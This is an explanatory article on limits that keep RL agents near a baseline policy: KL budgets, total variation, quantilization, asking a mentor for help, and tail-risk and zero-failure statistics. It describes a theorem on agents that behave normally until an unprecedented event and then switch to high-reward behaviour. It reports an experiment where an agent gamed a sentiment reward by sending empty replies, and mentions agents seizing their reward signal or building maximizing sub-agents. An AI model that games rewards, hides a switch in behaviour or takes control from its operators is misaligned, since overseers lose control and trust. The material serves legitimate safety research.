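An agent with a KL budget can delete the archive much more often than the imitator, which deletes it 1% of the time. Deleting it every time puts the agent only ln 100 = 4.6 nats from the imitator. Even if the employee had a one-in-a-billion chance of deleting the archive, which would make the divergence finite, the same agent would be 20.7 nats from the employee. A budget of 5 nats therefore allows this policy when measured from the imitator but forbids it when measured from the employee.

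The problem comes from the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Imitation learning generally keeps KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small. Assigning 1% probability to an action the demonstrator never takes barely increases this divergence. The limit on the agent uses the opposite order, where those small mistaken probabilities matter most.

### Predicting with every possible program

A better imitator would assign deletion a probability of less than 1%. Cohen and colleagues analyse Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction from the 1960s, to find out whether an ideal imitator would make a KL budget safe.

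In one form of Bayesian imitation, the imitator keeps many hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis is a program that gives a probability for every possible next action, and each has a weight. When the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the program gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. For example, if there are only two programs, with equal weights, and they gave the action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

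The starting weights favour short programs. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of a string or behaviour is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs about a million bits. Complexity doesn't measure running time. Perfect chess play has low complexity because a short program can produce it by trying every possible game, even though that program would take far too long to run.

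Solomonoff induction uses every possible program of this kind, so no computer can run it exactly. Cohen and colleagues study it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

### A new behaviour for a one-time cost

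Their main theorem says that an agent can earn close to the maximum reward while staying fairly close to this ideal imitator, however safely the demonstrator behaved. It needs an unprecedented event, meaning something that has not happened before in the agent's history. Suppose the employee's records end in 2029 and the agent is still working on 1 January 2030. "The year is 2030 or later" is unprecedented and very easy to describe. The proof then has five steps:

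1. Write a program that searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds a chosen target. The program can be short even if the search takes an astronomically long time.
2. Take any program in the imitator's collection and add an instruction to behave as before until 2030, then switch to the policy that the search finds. The collection contains every program, so it already contains this one.
3. Count the extra bits. The total is at most Δ = d + K(reward) + K(event) + K(target), where d is the fixed length of the instructions for searching and switching. The modified program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
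4. Compare the two programs on the records. They made identical predictions until 2030, so every observation multiplied both weights by the same factor. The ratio between them is still at least 2^(−Δ).
5. Add up the weights. The originals' weights sum to 1, so the modified programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total, and they all predict the new behaviour from now on.

The imitator therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the new policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio can't exceed Δ × ln 2, so

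KL(new policy‖imitator) ≤ Δ × ln 2 nats, over the whole rest of the agent's life.

If Δ is 20 bits, the modified programs hold about a millionth of the weight. The imitator would hardly ever switch by itself, but an agent can switch with certainty while diverging from the imitator by 13.9 nats. Over 1,000 actions, that averages 0.014 nats per action.

The agent uses almost all of this at the start. The imitator bases each prediction on the whole history, including what the agent has just done. Suppose the unmodified programs give each of the new actions a probability of 0.1. The first six actions use 13.1 nats and the next 994 use 0.7 between them. After a few actions, the switching programs have predicted the history so much better than the others that they hold most of the weight in the average, and the imitator predicts that the new behaviour will continue.

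The printed theorem has a units error. It divides Δ by log 2, but the proof supports multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, the printed bound for 20 bits is 28.9 nats instead of 13.9. The printed bound is still true but about twice as loose as necessary. With logarithms to base 2, log 2 equals 1, so both versions give 20 bits. The correction strengthens the argument because it shows that an agent can make the switch with about half the budget the printed bound suggests.

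An agent also doesn't have to attract attention before the event. The KL divergence adds up over steps, so the agent can imitate the baseline until then and keep its whole KL budget for afterwards.

### Why more data helps so slowly

If the records continued into 2030, the imitator would learn what the employee does that year, and the switching programs in the example would lose their weight. But the agent needs only one simple event that the records don't contain. More data makes the imitator safer only by adding such events to the records, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens very slowly. As the history grows, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

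The proof uses the event "step T has arrived", which first occurs at step T and is about as complex as the number T. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. After a million recorded steps, step 10⁷ is still in the future, and after a trillion, step 10¹³ is. With a million times as much data, the exponent is only one digit longer, so the budget needed to exploit the event rises by only about 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats.

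Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest new thing that happened to them in the past month with the simplest new thing that happened in their second month of life. They also note that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

The proof covers events at any time in the future, but an agent that runs for an afternoon may never reach step 10¹³. Such an agent would need some other simple event to occur while it was running.

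The other qualification is that the theorem depends slightly on the amount of data, although Cohen and colleagues describe it as independent of that amount apart from the event's complexity. The search program's stopping rule uses the target reward multiplied by the imitator's probability for the entire history. If that probability is around 2^(−1,000,000,000), writing down the exponent takes about 30 bits unless it has a shorter description. They acknowledge that this term is harder to understand and suggest that simple patterns could shorten it. Even without such patterns, it grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the history's length in bits, so more data still offers only weak protection.

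### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether real systems behave at all like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open language model. They used the version trained only to predict text. In a written conversation, Mixtral played a student and the agent played the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The baseline policy was Mixtral's predictions of what the teacher would write.

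They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but the agent ignored it once it found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a KL budget into the policy. For each token, a network proposes changes to Mixtral's probabilities and chooses how much of the remaining budget to use. The program then mixes the proposal with Mixtral's probabilities in the proportion that produces that divergence. For example, if Mixtral gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the network proposes it with near certainty, using 1.61 nats raises the probability to about one half.

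With a budget of 20 nats per episode, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. This raised the total reward because the agent received a reward for each reply. If a friendly exchange took 40 tokens and scored 0.9, six would fit into 256 tokens and score 5.4 in total. If an empty exchange took 8 tokens, 32 would fit and score 16. The agent also removed the blank lines between turns, which left room for more replies.

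A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to remove the blank lines or make silence certain. The agent still used nearly all of it to make silence more likely, with moderate success. At both budgets, it used a large part in the first few replies, much as in the proof. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them.

An outcome that takes 10 nats of KL divergence to make certain has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the baseline. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who writes, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's behavior differs more from that of the people who wrote Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral's. Their guess is plausible, but nobody measured how those people behave.

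GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the less heavily trained teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

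The reported margins of error, between 2 and 5 percentage points, match those expected from about 300 independent comparisons. But the transcripts came from only three trained agents at each budget, so the actual uncertainty is larger than the reported margins. A language model judged the transcripts, and Cohen and colleagues report no human ratings.

They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable if the aim is to study well-trained agents, but its failure to exploit the reward as well as the others did is useful evidence about how easily training finds such exploits.

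### The total matters more than the rate

Cohen and colleagues next retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though a lower divergence per token might be expected to make the teacher behave more like Mixtral. Once an agent has used part of its budget to establish the pattern, a longer conversation mostly adds more empty replies.

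A comparison at equal rates supports the same conclusion. An agent with 20 nats for 512 tokens and one with 10 nats for 256 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token of transcript, but the one with 20 nats sent empty replies more often.

Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to judge a language model by its total divergence rather than its divergence per token. A model limited to an average of 0.01 nats per token can diverge by 20 nats over 2,000 tokens, and by 10,000 nats over one long task of a million tokens. Any fixed limit per step eventually allows any one-time switch, provided the agent can save up unused divergence or the limit applies only to the average.

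Even a strict limit on the total may constrain the agent less than it seems to. The theorem concerns one budget for the agent's whole life, while a chatbot usually starts each conversation with an empty history and, under a limit per conversation, a full budget. It has to use some of that budget to make the switch again in each conversation, but the budget is large enough each time. Over 1,000 conversations, a limit of 20 nats each allows 20,000 nats in total.

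### How much the theorem predicts about real systems

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show, but it doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that policies close to the maximum reward are simple. Silence is simple and probably the best behaviour for this reward, but Cohen and colleagues point out that its being optimal isn't what makes it simple. The experiment didn't involve a search for an unprecedented event. The simulated student also weakened the experiment. It was Mixtral set to choose its most likely words almost every time, and a real student might have complained. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still describes present systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

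The theorem also doesn't specify Δ. Twenty bits is a convenient illustration, and the true number could be much larger. A hundred characters of ordinary code, at 8 bits each, take 800 bits, or about 555 nats. Cohen and colleagues call the constant d small because the code needs only a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, but even a short program can take more nats than a KL limit allows. A limit of 20 nats for an agent's whole life might therefore prevent the switch in the proof, but it would also leave the agent very little room to improve on the demonstrator.

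A policy within the budget can be dangerous only if training finds it. The search in the proof would take an impossible amount of computing, and a real agent has to find a high-reward strategy by trial and error or by planning. This is a good reason not to read the theorem as a forecast for current models. It is less reassuring about future models, because developers are trying to make agents better at this kind of search.

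Another objection is that an agent in a truly new situation should find its reward as hard to predict as the demonstrator's behaviour, and so be unable to exploit the imitator's uncertainty. This holds in some cases, but in new situations reward is often easier to predict than behaviour. A chess player can recognize checkmate in a position they have never seen, even if they can't predict which moves a given player would have made to reach it.

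Practical imitators also differ from the ideal one. A policy cloned by counting how often each action was recorded in a situation gives zero probability to any action never recorded there, so no finite KL budget would let an agent take it. Such a clone may also rule out good actions. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that this can stop later reinforcement learning from even matching the demonstrator. They instead train robot policies to spread their probability more widely where demonstrations are scarce. For example, with three possible actions and no prior preference among them, an action absent from five recordings gets a probability of 1/8, and one absent from 500 gets about 0.2%.

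In simulated and real robot tasks, this made later training more effective without making the initial policy worse. Wagenmaker and colleagues use the policy as a starting point, not as a safety limit, so their results don't contradict the theorem, but they do show that developers have a practical reason to build imitators that give probability to a wider range of actions. If such a policy became the baseline for a KL limit, an agent could raise an action's probability from 1/8 to 1 using only 2.1 nats of KL divergence.

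The last assumption is that earning nearly the maximum reward would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of the reward signal from its operators. If the reward captured everything the designers wanted, the theorem would be reassuring, because the agent could improve greatly with little downside. The argument therefore applies to flawed rewards and is strongest where the worst behaviour also earns the most.

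### Taking the lowest probability and asking for help

Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit on total variation distance does worse than the KL limit, so they keep the KL limit and propose changing the imitator. Their replacement comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It also weighs many models of the demonstrator, but instead of averaging their predictions, it keeps the models that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

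A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every other model at least as likely. Suppose α is 0.05 and three models of the employee have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. All three are plausible, since even the least likely needs a weight of only 0.05.

| | Wait | Reply | Delete the archive | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
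| Model B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | – |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |
| Weighted average | 0.65 | 0.334 | 0.016 | – |
| Lowest probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the baseline is the weighted average of the models' probabilities, an agent can make deletion certain with a penalty of 4.1 nats. If the baseline uses the lowest probabilities instead, the penalty is infinite and stays infinite however many strange models the collection contains, because adding a model can raise the average but not the minimum.

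The guarantee follows in one step. If the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lower baseline probabilities can only increase the divergence, so

KL(agent‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator).

Any agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, that probability is at least 99%.

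They also bound the requests for help. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because the sum is finite, requests must become rarer, though they may never stop. A request probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. But with three actions and the values of w and α above, the right-hand side is about 7 × 10¹⁹, so we can infer almost nothing from the theorem alone about how much help a real agent would need.

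A small simulation is more encouraging. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if it becomes clear that someone has misjudged their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million models of her choices. In one case, the probability of a recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across the plausible models, so the imitator used the lowest value, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weights, the theorem's bound for this task is around 10⁵⁰.

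Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely when the imitator acts alone. This bound is weak too. With the same illustrative values and 1,000 steps, it drops below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−180,000,000). In practice, it offers hardly any protection against things the demonstrator does very rarely, although it does protect against things the demonstrator would never do.

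### What a practical version would need

The cautious imitator needs a collection that contains an exact model of the demonstrator and a good choice of α, which requires an estimate of the true model's starting weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that both requirements are serious weaknesses and that an exact model of a person is often unattainable. If every model in the table had given deletion a probability of at least 0.01, taking the lowest would still let an agent make deletion certain with a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats.

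Disagreement also uses up the budget. In the table, the lowest probabilities of the three actions sum to 0.8, so an agent that always acts without help diverges by at least ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats per step, even if it copies the demonstrator perfectly. A budget of 20 nats would last at most about 90 steps. The agent then has to ask for help to continue, which is safe in an office but may not be possible in a moving car.

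In 2024, Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test and knew of no leading language model trained on this principle. They suggested that several separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but hesitated to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because models trained on similar data may share a blind spot.

A related method does run on existing models. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine k models without knowing which are safe. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

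(average of the s lowest probabilities for that output) / (average of all k probabilities).

The algorithm abstains after R rejections. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. With s and R both set to 1, the algorithm produces exactly the lowest probabilities in the table and abstains where the cautious imitator would ask for help. With s at 2 and R still at 1, it deletes the archive 1% of the time and abstains 10% of the time. Setting R to 5 cuts abstention to 0.001% and raises deletion to only 1.1%, well below the guaranteed maximum of 5%.

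Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial distributions and on image generation. It doesn't learn from a demonstrator or require anyone to find the true model, but at least some of the models must be safe, and those must give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Harmless language models may overlap very little, because two models can write equally good answers in different words. When the overlap is that small, the algorithm abstains most of the time.

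*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns from a known class of policies and asks a mentor for help when its situation is too far from any it has seen before. The paper proves that the agent's average loss of reward relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both fall to zero over time, even when some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to nearby ones, so the agent, like García and Fernández's method, needs a distance measure that reflects the differences that matter.

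The protection weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the average loss after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)). After a million steps, the bound is about 3% of its initial value if n is 1, and 53% if n is 10. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with each pixel treated as a separate number (n = 10,000), it is still above 99.9%.

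## Choosing what to measure as safety

Asking a mentor for help and staying within a KL budget both keep an agent close to someone it can trust. Experiments so far have measured safety as this closeness, as the number of harmful events such as collisions, or as the agent's reward compared with the baseline policy's. A policy can score perfectly on one of these measures and very badly on another. An exact copy of a reckless driver, for example, is at distance zero from its baseline but collides very often.

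| Measure | What designers must know first | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the baseline | the baseline's probabilities, or enough recordings to estimate them | anything the baseline does wrong; small changes whose effects accumulate |
| Harmful events | which events count and how to detect them | events nobody listed; events too rare to appear in a test |
| Reward relative to the baseline | the true reward, at least on a sample of behaviour | harms the reward leaves out; rare disasters that a higher average outweighs |

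Counting unsafe events requires a list of dangers, while measuring distance from the baseline does not. Laidlaw and colleagues rightly object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints, but writing constraints is often easier. A rule against collisions takes one line, whereas a full reward for driving has to weigh arrival time against comfort and traffic law. Comparing rewards requires the most knowledge, and its guarantees cover only the average.

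### A one-in-a-million disaster

Suppose a disaster happens in one episode in a million under the baseline policy. The highest probability it can reach under an agent that must stay within a set distance of the baseline depends heavily on the kind of distance used.

We can find it by sorting all possible episodes into two groups, those with the disaster and those without. Merging outcomes this way never increases any of the distances below, so an agent within the limit over whole episodes is also within it over the two groups. Let p be the baseline's probability of disaster and x the agent's.

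- **KL divergence.** The agent must satisfy x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)] ≤ budget. At x = 0.76, the left side is 10.29 − 0.34 = 9.95 nats, and at 0.77 it exceeds 10. With a budget of 1 nat, x can reach 0.095.
- **χ² divergence.** The two terms combine into (x − p)² / [p(1 − p)]. If this is at most 10, x is at most p + √[10p(1 − p)], or about 0.0032.
- **Total variation distance.** This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. With a limit of 0.1, x is at most p + 0.1.
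- **Probability ratio.** If no outcome may become more than 100 times as likely as under the baseline, x is at most 100p.

The last column repeats the calculation for a disaster that is a thousand times rarer.

| Limit | Highest probability if p is one in a million | Highest probability if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| KL of 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| χ² of 10 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
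| Total variation of 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Ratio of 100 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

An agent can reach each of these figures by raising the probability of disaster and scaling down the probabilities of all other outcomes proportionally, so the bounds can't be improved without further assumptions. They are tighter than Pinsker's inequality, which doesn't depend on how rare an event is and allows an increase of 71 percentage points at 1 nat.

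The limits in the table are not equally strict, so the table should not be read as a ranking. Any of these limits can keep the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to 0.01% if designers make it small enough. That would take a KL budget of 0.00036 nats, a χ² limit of 0.0098 or a total variation limit of 0.0001.

The limits differ in how much useful change they allow for the same protection. Suppose a pilot takes the river route on 1% of flights, and the agent learns that this route is always best. Taking it every time makes it 100 times as likely, which the ratio limit allows. The same change has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, a χ² of 99 and a total variation distance of 0.99, so it would break every other limit in the table except the 10-nat budget. A ratio limit lets the agent always take an action that is common under the pilot's policy, but it still keeps rare actions unlikely.

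Every one of these figures also depends on p, and designers seldom know how often their baseline causes a disaster that rare.

### Why total variation is a poor limit

A total variation limit of 0.1 lets an agent raise the probability of a disaster by up to 10 percentage points, whether the disaster was rare or impossible under the baseline. Worse, Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes its expected reward under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the baseline are the ones that are best for the reward.

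The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy gives an action that isn't the best a higher probability than the baseline does. The agent could move a small amount of that probability to a sequence of the best actions. Removing it brings the policy closer to the baseline by that amount, and adding it to the best actions moves the policy away by at most the same amount. The new policy is no further from the baseline but has a higher expected reward, so the original policy was not optimal.

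Suppose a helicopter has three flight plans, and the reckless one earns the highest proxy reward. The table compares the best policy under a total variation limit of 0.1 with the best policy under a KL budget of 0.02 nats.

| | Careful | Brisk | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Baseline probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 in a million |
| Best policy, total variation limit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
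| Best policy, KL budget | 0.501 | 0.499 | 1.9 in a million |

Both agents are about 0.1 from the baseline in total variation. The first moves all of that probability to the reckless plan, because total variation counts every unit of moved probability equally, wherever it goes. The second flies briskly more often, because making a plan that is rare under the baseline more likely raises KL divergence more. If the reckless plan earned several hundred points instead of 7, the gain would outweigh the added divergence, and the second agent would choose it more often too.

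The theorem holds even if the baseline perfectly imitates a trusted person. Like the theorem about KL budgets, it is worrying only if the reward is flawed.

### Quantilization

The ratio limit comes from quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by expected reward, keeps the top share q of the baseline's probability, and chooses at random from what is left. With q at 0.01, a program could sample 10,000 flight plans from the baseline, keep the 100 with the highest predicted reward, and fly one of those at random.

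Discarding 99% of the probability makes each remaining plan 100 times as likely, and in general

quantilizer's probability of an action ≤ baseline's probability / q.

A quantilizer takes each action with at most 1/q times the baseline's probability. Multiplying these probabilities by each action's cost and summing shows that its expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives this limit as 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. The limit holds even if the cost is unknown, as long as it is never negative. Quantilization also achieves the highest expected reward possible under the limit on probabilities, because it gives the most rewarding actions as much probability as the limit allows.

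Keeping the best of n samples, the method Gao and colleagues used on language models, also limits the probability ratio. A disastrous action can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so it becomes at most n times as likely as under the baseline. The best of 100 samples averages the 99.0th percentile of the baseline's reward, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01, which has the same limit of 100, averages the 99.5th.

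The drawback is that the agent can never do anything the baseline wouldn't, and each increase in proxy reward loosens the guarantee. Suppose the baseline averages 10 points of proxy reward and does 1 point of harm that the proxy leaves out, for a net of 9. If the top half of its actions average 13, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 can at most double the average harm, so it nets at least 13 − 2 = 11. If the top tenth average 16, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 can multiply the harm by up to ten, so its guaranteed net is only 16 − 10 = 6, which is less than the baseline's.

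*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the proxy's errors all being in one direction. If some actions are much better than the proxy indicates, a quantilizer may discard them. When hidden gains and hidden losses can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies: driving a car out of a valley, playing video pinball, and controlling a hopping robot. People controlled the robot for 3,835 episodes. The proxy was how far it leaned forward, and the true reward was how long it stayed up and how far it travelled. Carey ranked the episodes by proxy reward and trained clones on the best of them.

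In all three tasks, an agent trained only on the proxy exploited it, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey's abstract overstates the results by reporting that quantilization outperformed the comparison methods. Lack of data probably explains some of the quantilizers' weak results, since the top 1% of 3,835 episodes is only 38. The cloned policies also only approximate a quantilizer, so the ratio limit doesn't strictly apply to them.

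Long tasks are harder still because the ratios at each step multiply. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of 100 steps with q at 0.5, an episode can become 2^100 times as likely as under the baseline. To keep that ratio at 100, q would have to be about 0.955 at every step, so the agent could discard only the worst 4.5% of its options each time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead sets the limit over the whole task and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also adapts quantilization to multi-step tasks, but leaves designers to choose the threshold by hand.

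A quantilizer might also build a second agent that maximizes reward. MIRI replies that the quantilizer will avoid this if the baseline makes such delegation very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a less confident answer, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI's reply is reasonable for a baseline cloned from pilots but much weaker for one cloned from software engineers, who write optimization programs as part of their job.

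A penalty for departing from the baseline may not give the same protection. *When to use quantilization* notes that an agent rewarded for proxy reward plus the logarithm of the baseline's probability tends to settle on one action. If the baseline rarely took that action, the agent is now far more likely to take it, and any hidden cost may be far larger too. A true KL penalty reduces this risk because it also rewards the agent for spreading its probability across actions.

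### Averages, worst cases and severity

A single cost-weighted event count can hide the difference between frequent minor events and rare severe ones, even though counts look simpler than distances. Suppose one helicopter policy scrapes its landing gear on 10% of flights, at a cost of 1 each time. Another never scrapes it but crashes on one flight in 1,000, at a cost of 100. Both policies have an average cost of 0.1 per flight.

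| | Scraping policy | Crashing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events per 1,000 flights | 100 | 1 |
| Average cost per flight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99th percentile of cost | 1 | 0 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of flights | 1 | 10 |
| Worst possible cost | 1 | 100 |

The crashing policy is a hundred times safer by number of events, and the two policies are equal by average cost. The crashing policy is also safer by the 99th percentile, since crashes are too rare to affect it. The policy that never crashes is safer only by the measures in the last two rows.

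In finance, the percentile is called value at risk, and the average beyond it conditional value at risk. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2017) shows that an agent can maximize a chosen percentile by solving a series of ordinary reward problems. It cites Amazon, which optimizes the 99.9th percentile for its cloud services because many customers can be served badly even when the average is good. But a percentile doesn't measure how bad outcomes get beyond it, so the average of the worst cases is usually the better choice for safety.

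Judging policies by their worst outcome is the extreme version of the same idea. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, treats it as maximizing the lowest percentile. This criterion is rarely useful for comparing helicopter policies, because almost any policy could crash in a bad enough gust, so almost all of them would tie.

These tail measures need a lot of data. In a test of 300 flights, the worst 1% is three flights, and one lucky landing could change the result substantially. They also require a numerical severity for each event. Where people can't agree whether a crash is as bad as 100 scrapes or 10,000, reporting a separate count for each level of severity is better. Cornelisse and colleagues similarly reported the speed of collisions as well as their number.

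### Harm during training and harm afterwards

Most published safety figures describe the finished agent. For a real machine, the harm done while it learns counts as well:

total harm = training episodes × harm rate in training + episodes in use × harm rate in use.

Suppose a bold method crashes on 1% of 5,000 training flights and produces a policy that crashes once in 10,000 flights. A cautious method never crashes in training, but its policy crashes once in 1,000. Including training crashes, the bold method causes 51 crashes by the time its policy has flown 10,000 flights in use, and the cautious one causes 10. After 100,000 flights, the totals are 60 and 100. The bold method has fewer total crashes only after about 56,000 flights in use, so a manufacturer with a large fleet and a hospital with one machine could sensibly choose different methods.

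If training happens in a simulator, crashes hurt nobody and the first term is zero. We then need to know whether the simulator's harm rate predicts the real one.

### What a clean record proves

An agent that has never failed in testing may still fail. If the true failure rate is p and the n episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. A rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time is hard to believe, so the highest believable rate solves

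(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons reporting no deaths from new kinds of operation. Thirty operations without a death are consistent with a death rate of nearly 10%.

Showing that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 episodes takes 300,000 episodes without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 474,000 episodes in total.

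By this standard, the lack of failures in earlier experiments is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. García and Fernández's helicopter did not crash in 50,000 training episodes, which puts its crash rate below about 6 in 100,000 episodes. That rate is an average over all the policies used during learning, and the finished policy may be safer or less safe. In the travel agency experiment, the imitator that asked for help lost no clients in 20 runs, but the true chance of losing one could still be as high as 14% per run.

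Road deaths are so rare that using them to measure safety takes an impractical amount of test driving. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to do this. In the RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't show that cars are safe in terms of deaths and injuries before they go on sale.

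Simulating enough miles is easy, but making them independent is harder. A developer could run 10,000 recorded scenes 30 times each to get 300,000 episodes. If failures depend mainly on the scene, the repeats add very little information, and a record with no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate closer to 3 in 10,000 than to 3 in 300,000.

The rule can also mislead when people use it carelessly. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against comparing risks estimated by different methods. Suppose one agent has no crashes in 1,000 flights and another has one. If the first is given its upper limit of 0.3% and the second its observed rate of 0.1%, the agent that crashed looks safer. The paper also warns that adding limits together makes the estimate even more pessimistic. If none of ten kinds of failure occurs in 300 flights, each has a limit of 1%, and the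 ten limits add up to 10%. But the 300 flights had no failures of any kind, so the limit for all ten together is still 1%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that further calculations should use all the available information rather than deliberately conservative estimates. For an agent held near a baseline, that information might include the demonstrator's record. If pilots have crashed once in 10 million flights and the agent may make no outcome more than 100 times as likely as they do, its crash rate should be at most 1 in 100,000, a bound that would otherwise take about 300,000 crash-free test flights to establish. But the limit is actually set relative to a clone trained to imitate the pilots, so if the clone gives crashes a probability of 1 in 10,000, the agent may crash as often as once in 100 flights.

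### Why resemblance to people is not safety

When RAND did its study, the death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or about 33,000 deaths over the roughly 3 trillion miles they drove in a year. A car that drove exactly like the average person would score perfectly on any measure of human likeness but kill people at the same rate.

A policy can imitate its demonstrators almost perfectly and still be much more dangerous than they are. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's clone, for example, matched nearly all of the human drivers' actions but often left the road.

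A machine that copies human behaviour exactly may still be unsafe if its abilities differ from a person's. A person who follows the car ahead at 20 metres may rely on seeing through its windows to the brake lights beyond. An agent whose camera is too low to see those lights has less warning at the same distance. An agent that brakes earlier than any human driver looks strange, but the early braking may make it safer. Human likeness is worth measuring where other people have to predict what the agent will do, but it doesn't measure how many people get hurt.

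### Choosing a set of measures

Since no single measure covers everything, designers need several. A company that wants a helicopter to inspect power lines might choose them as follows.

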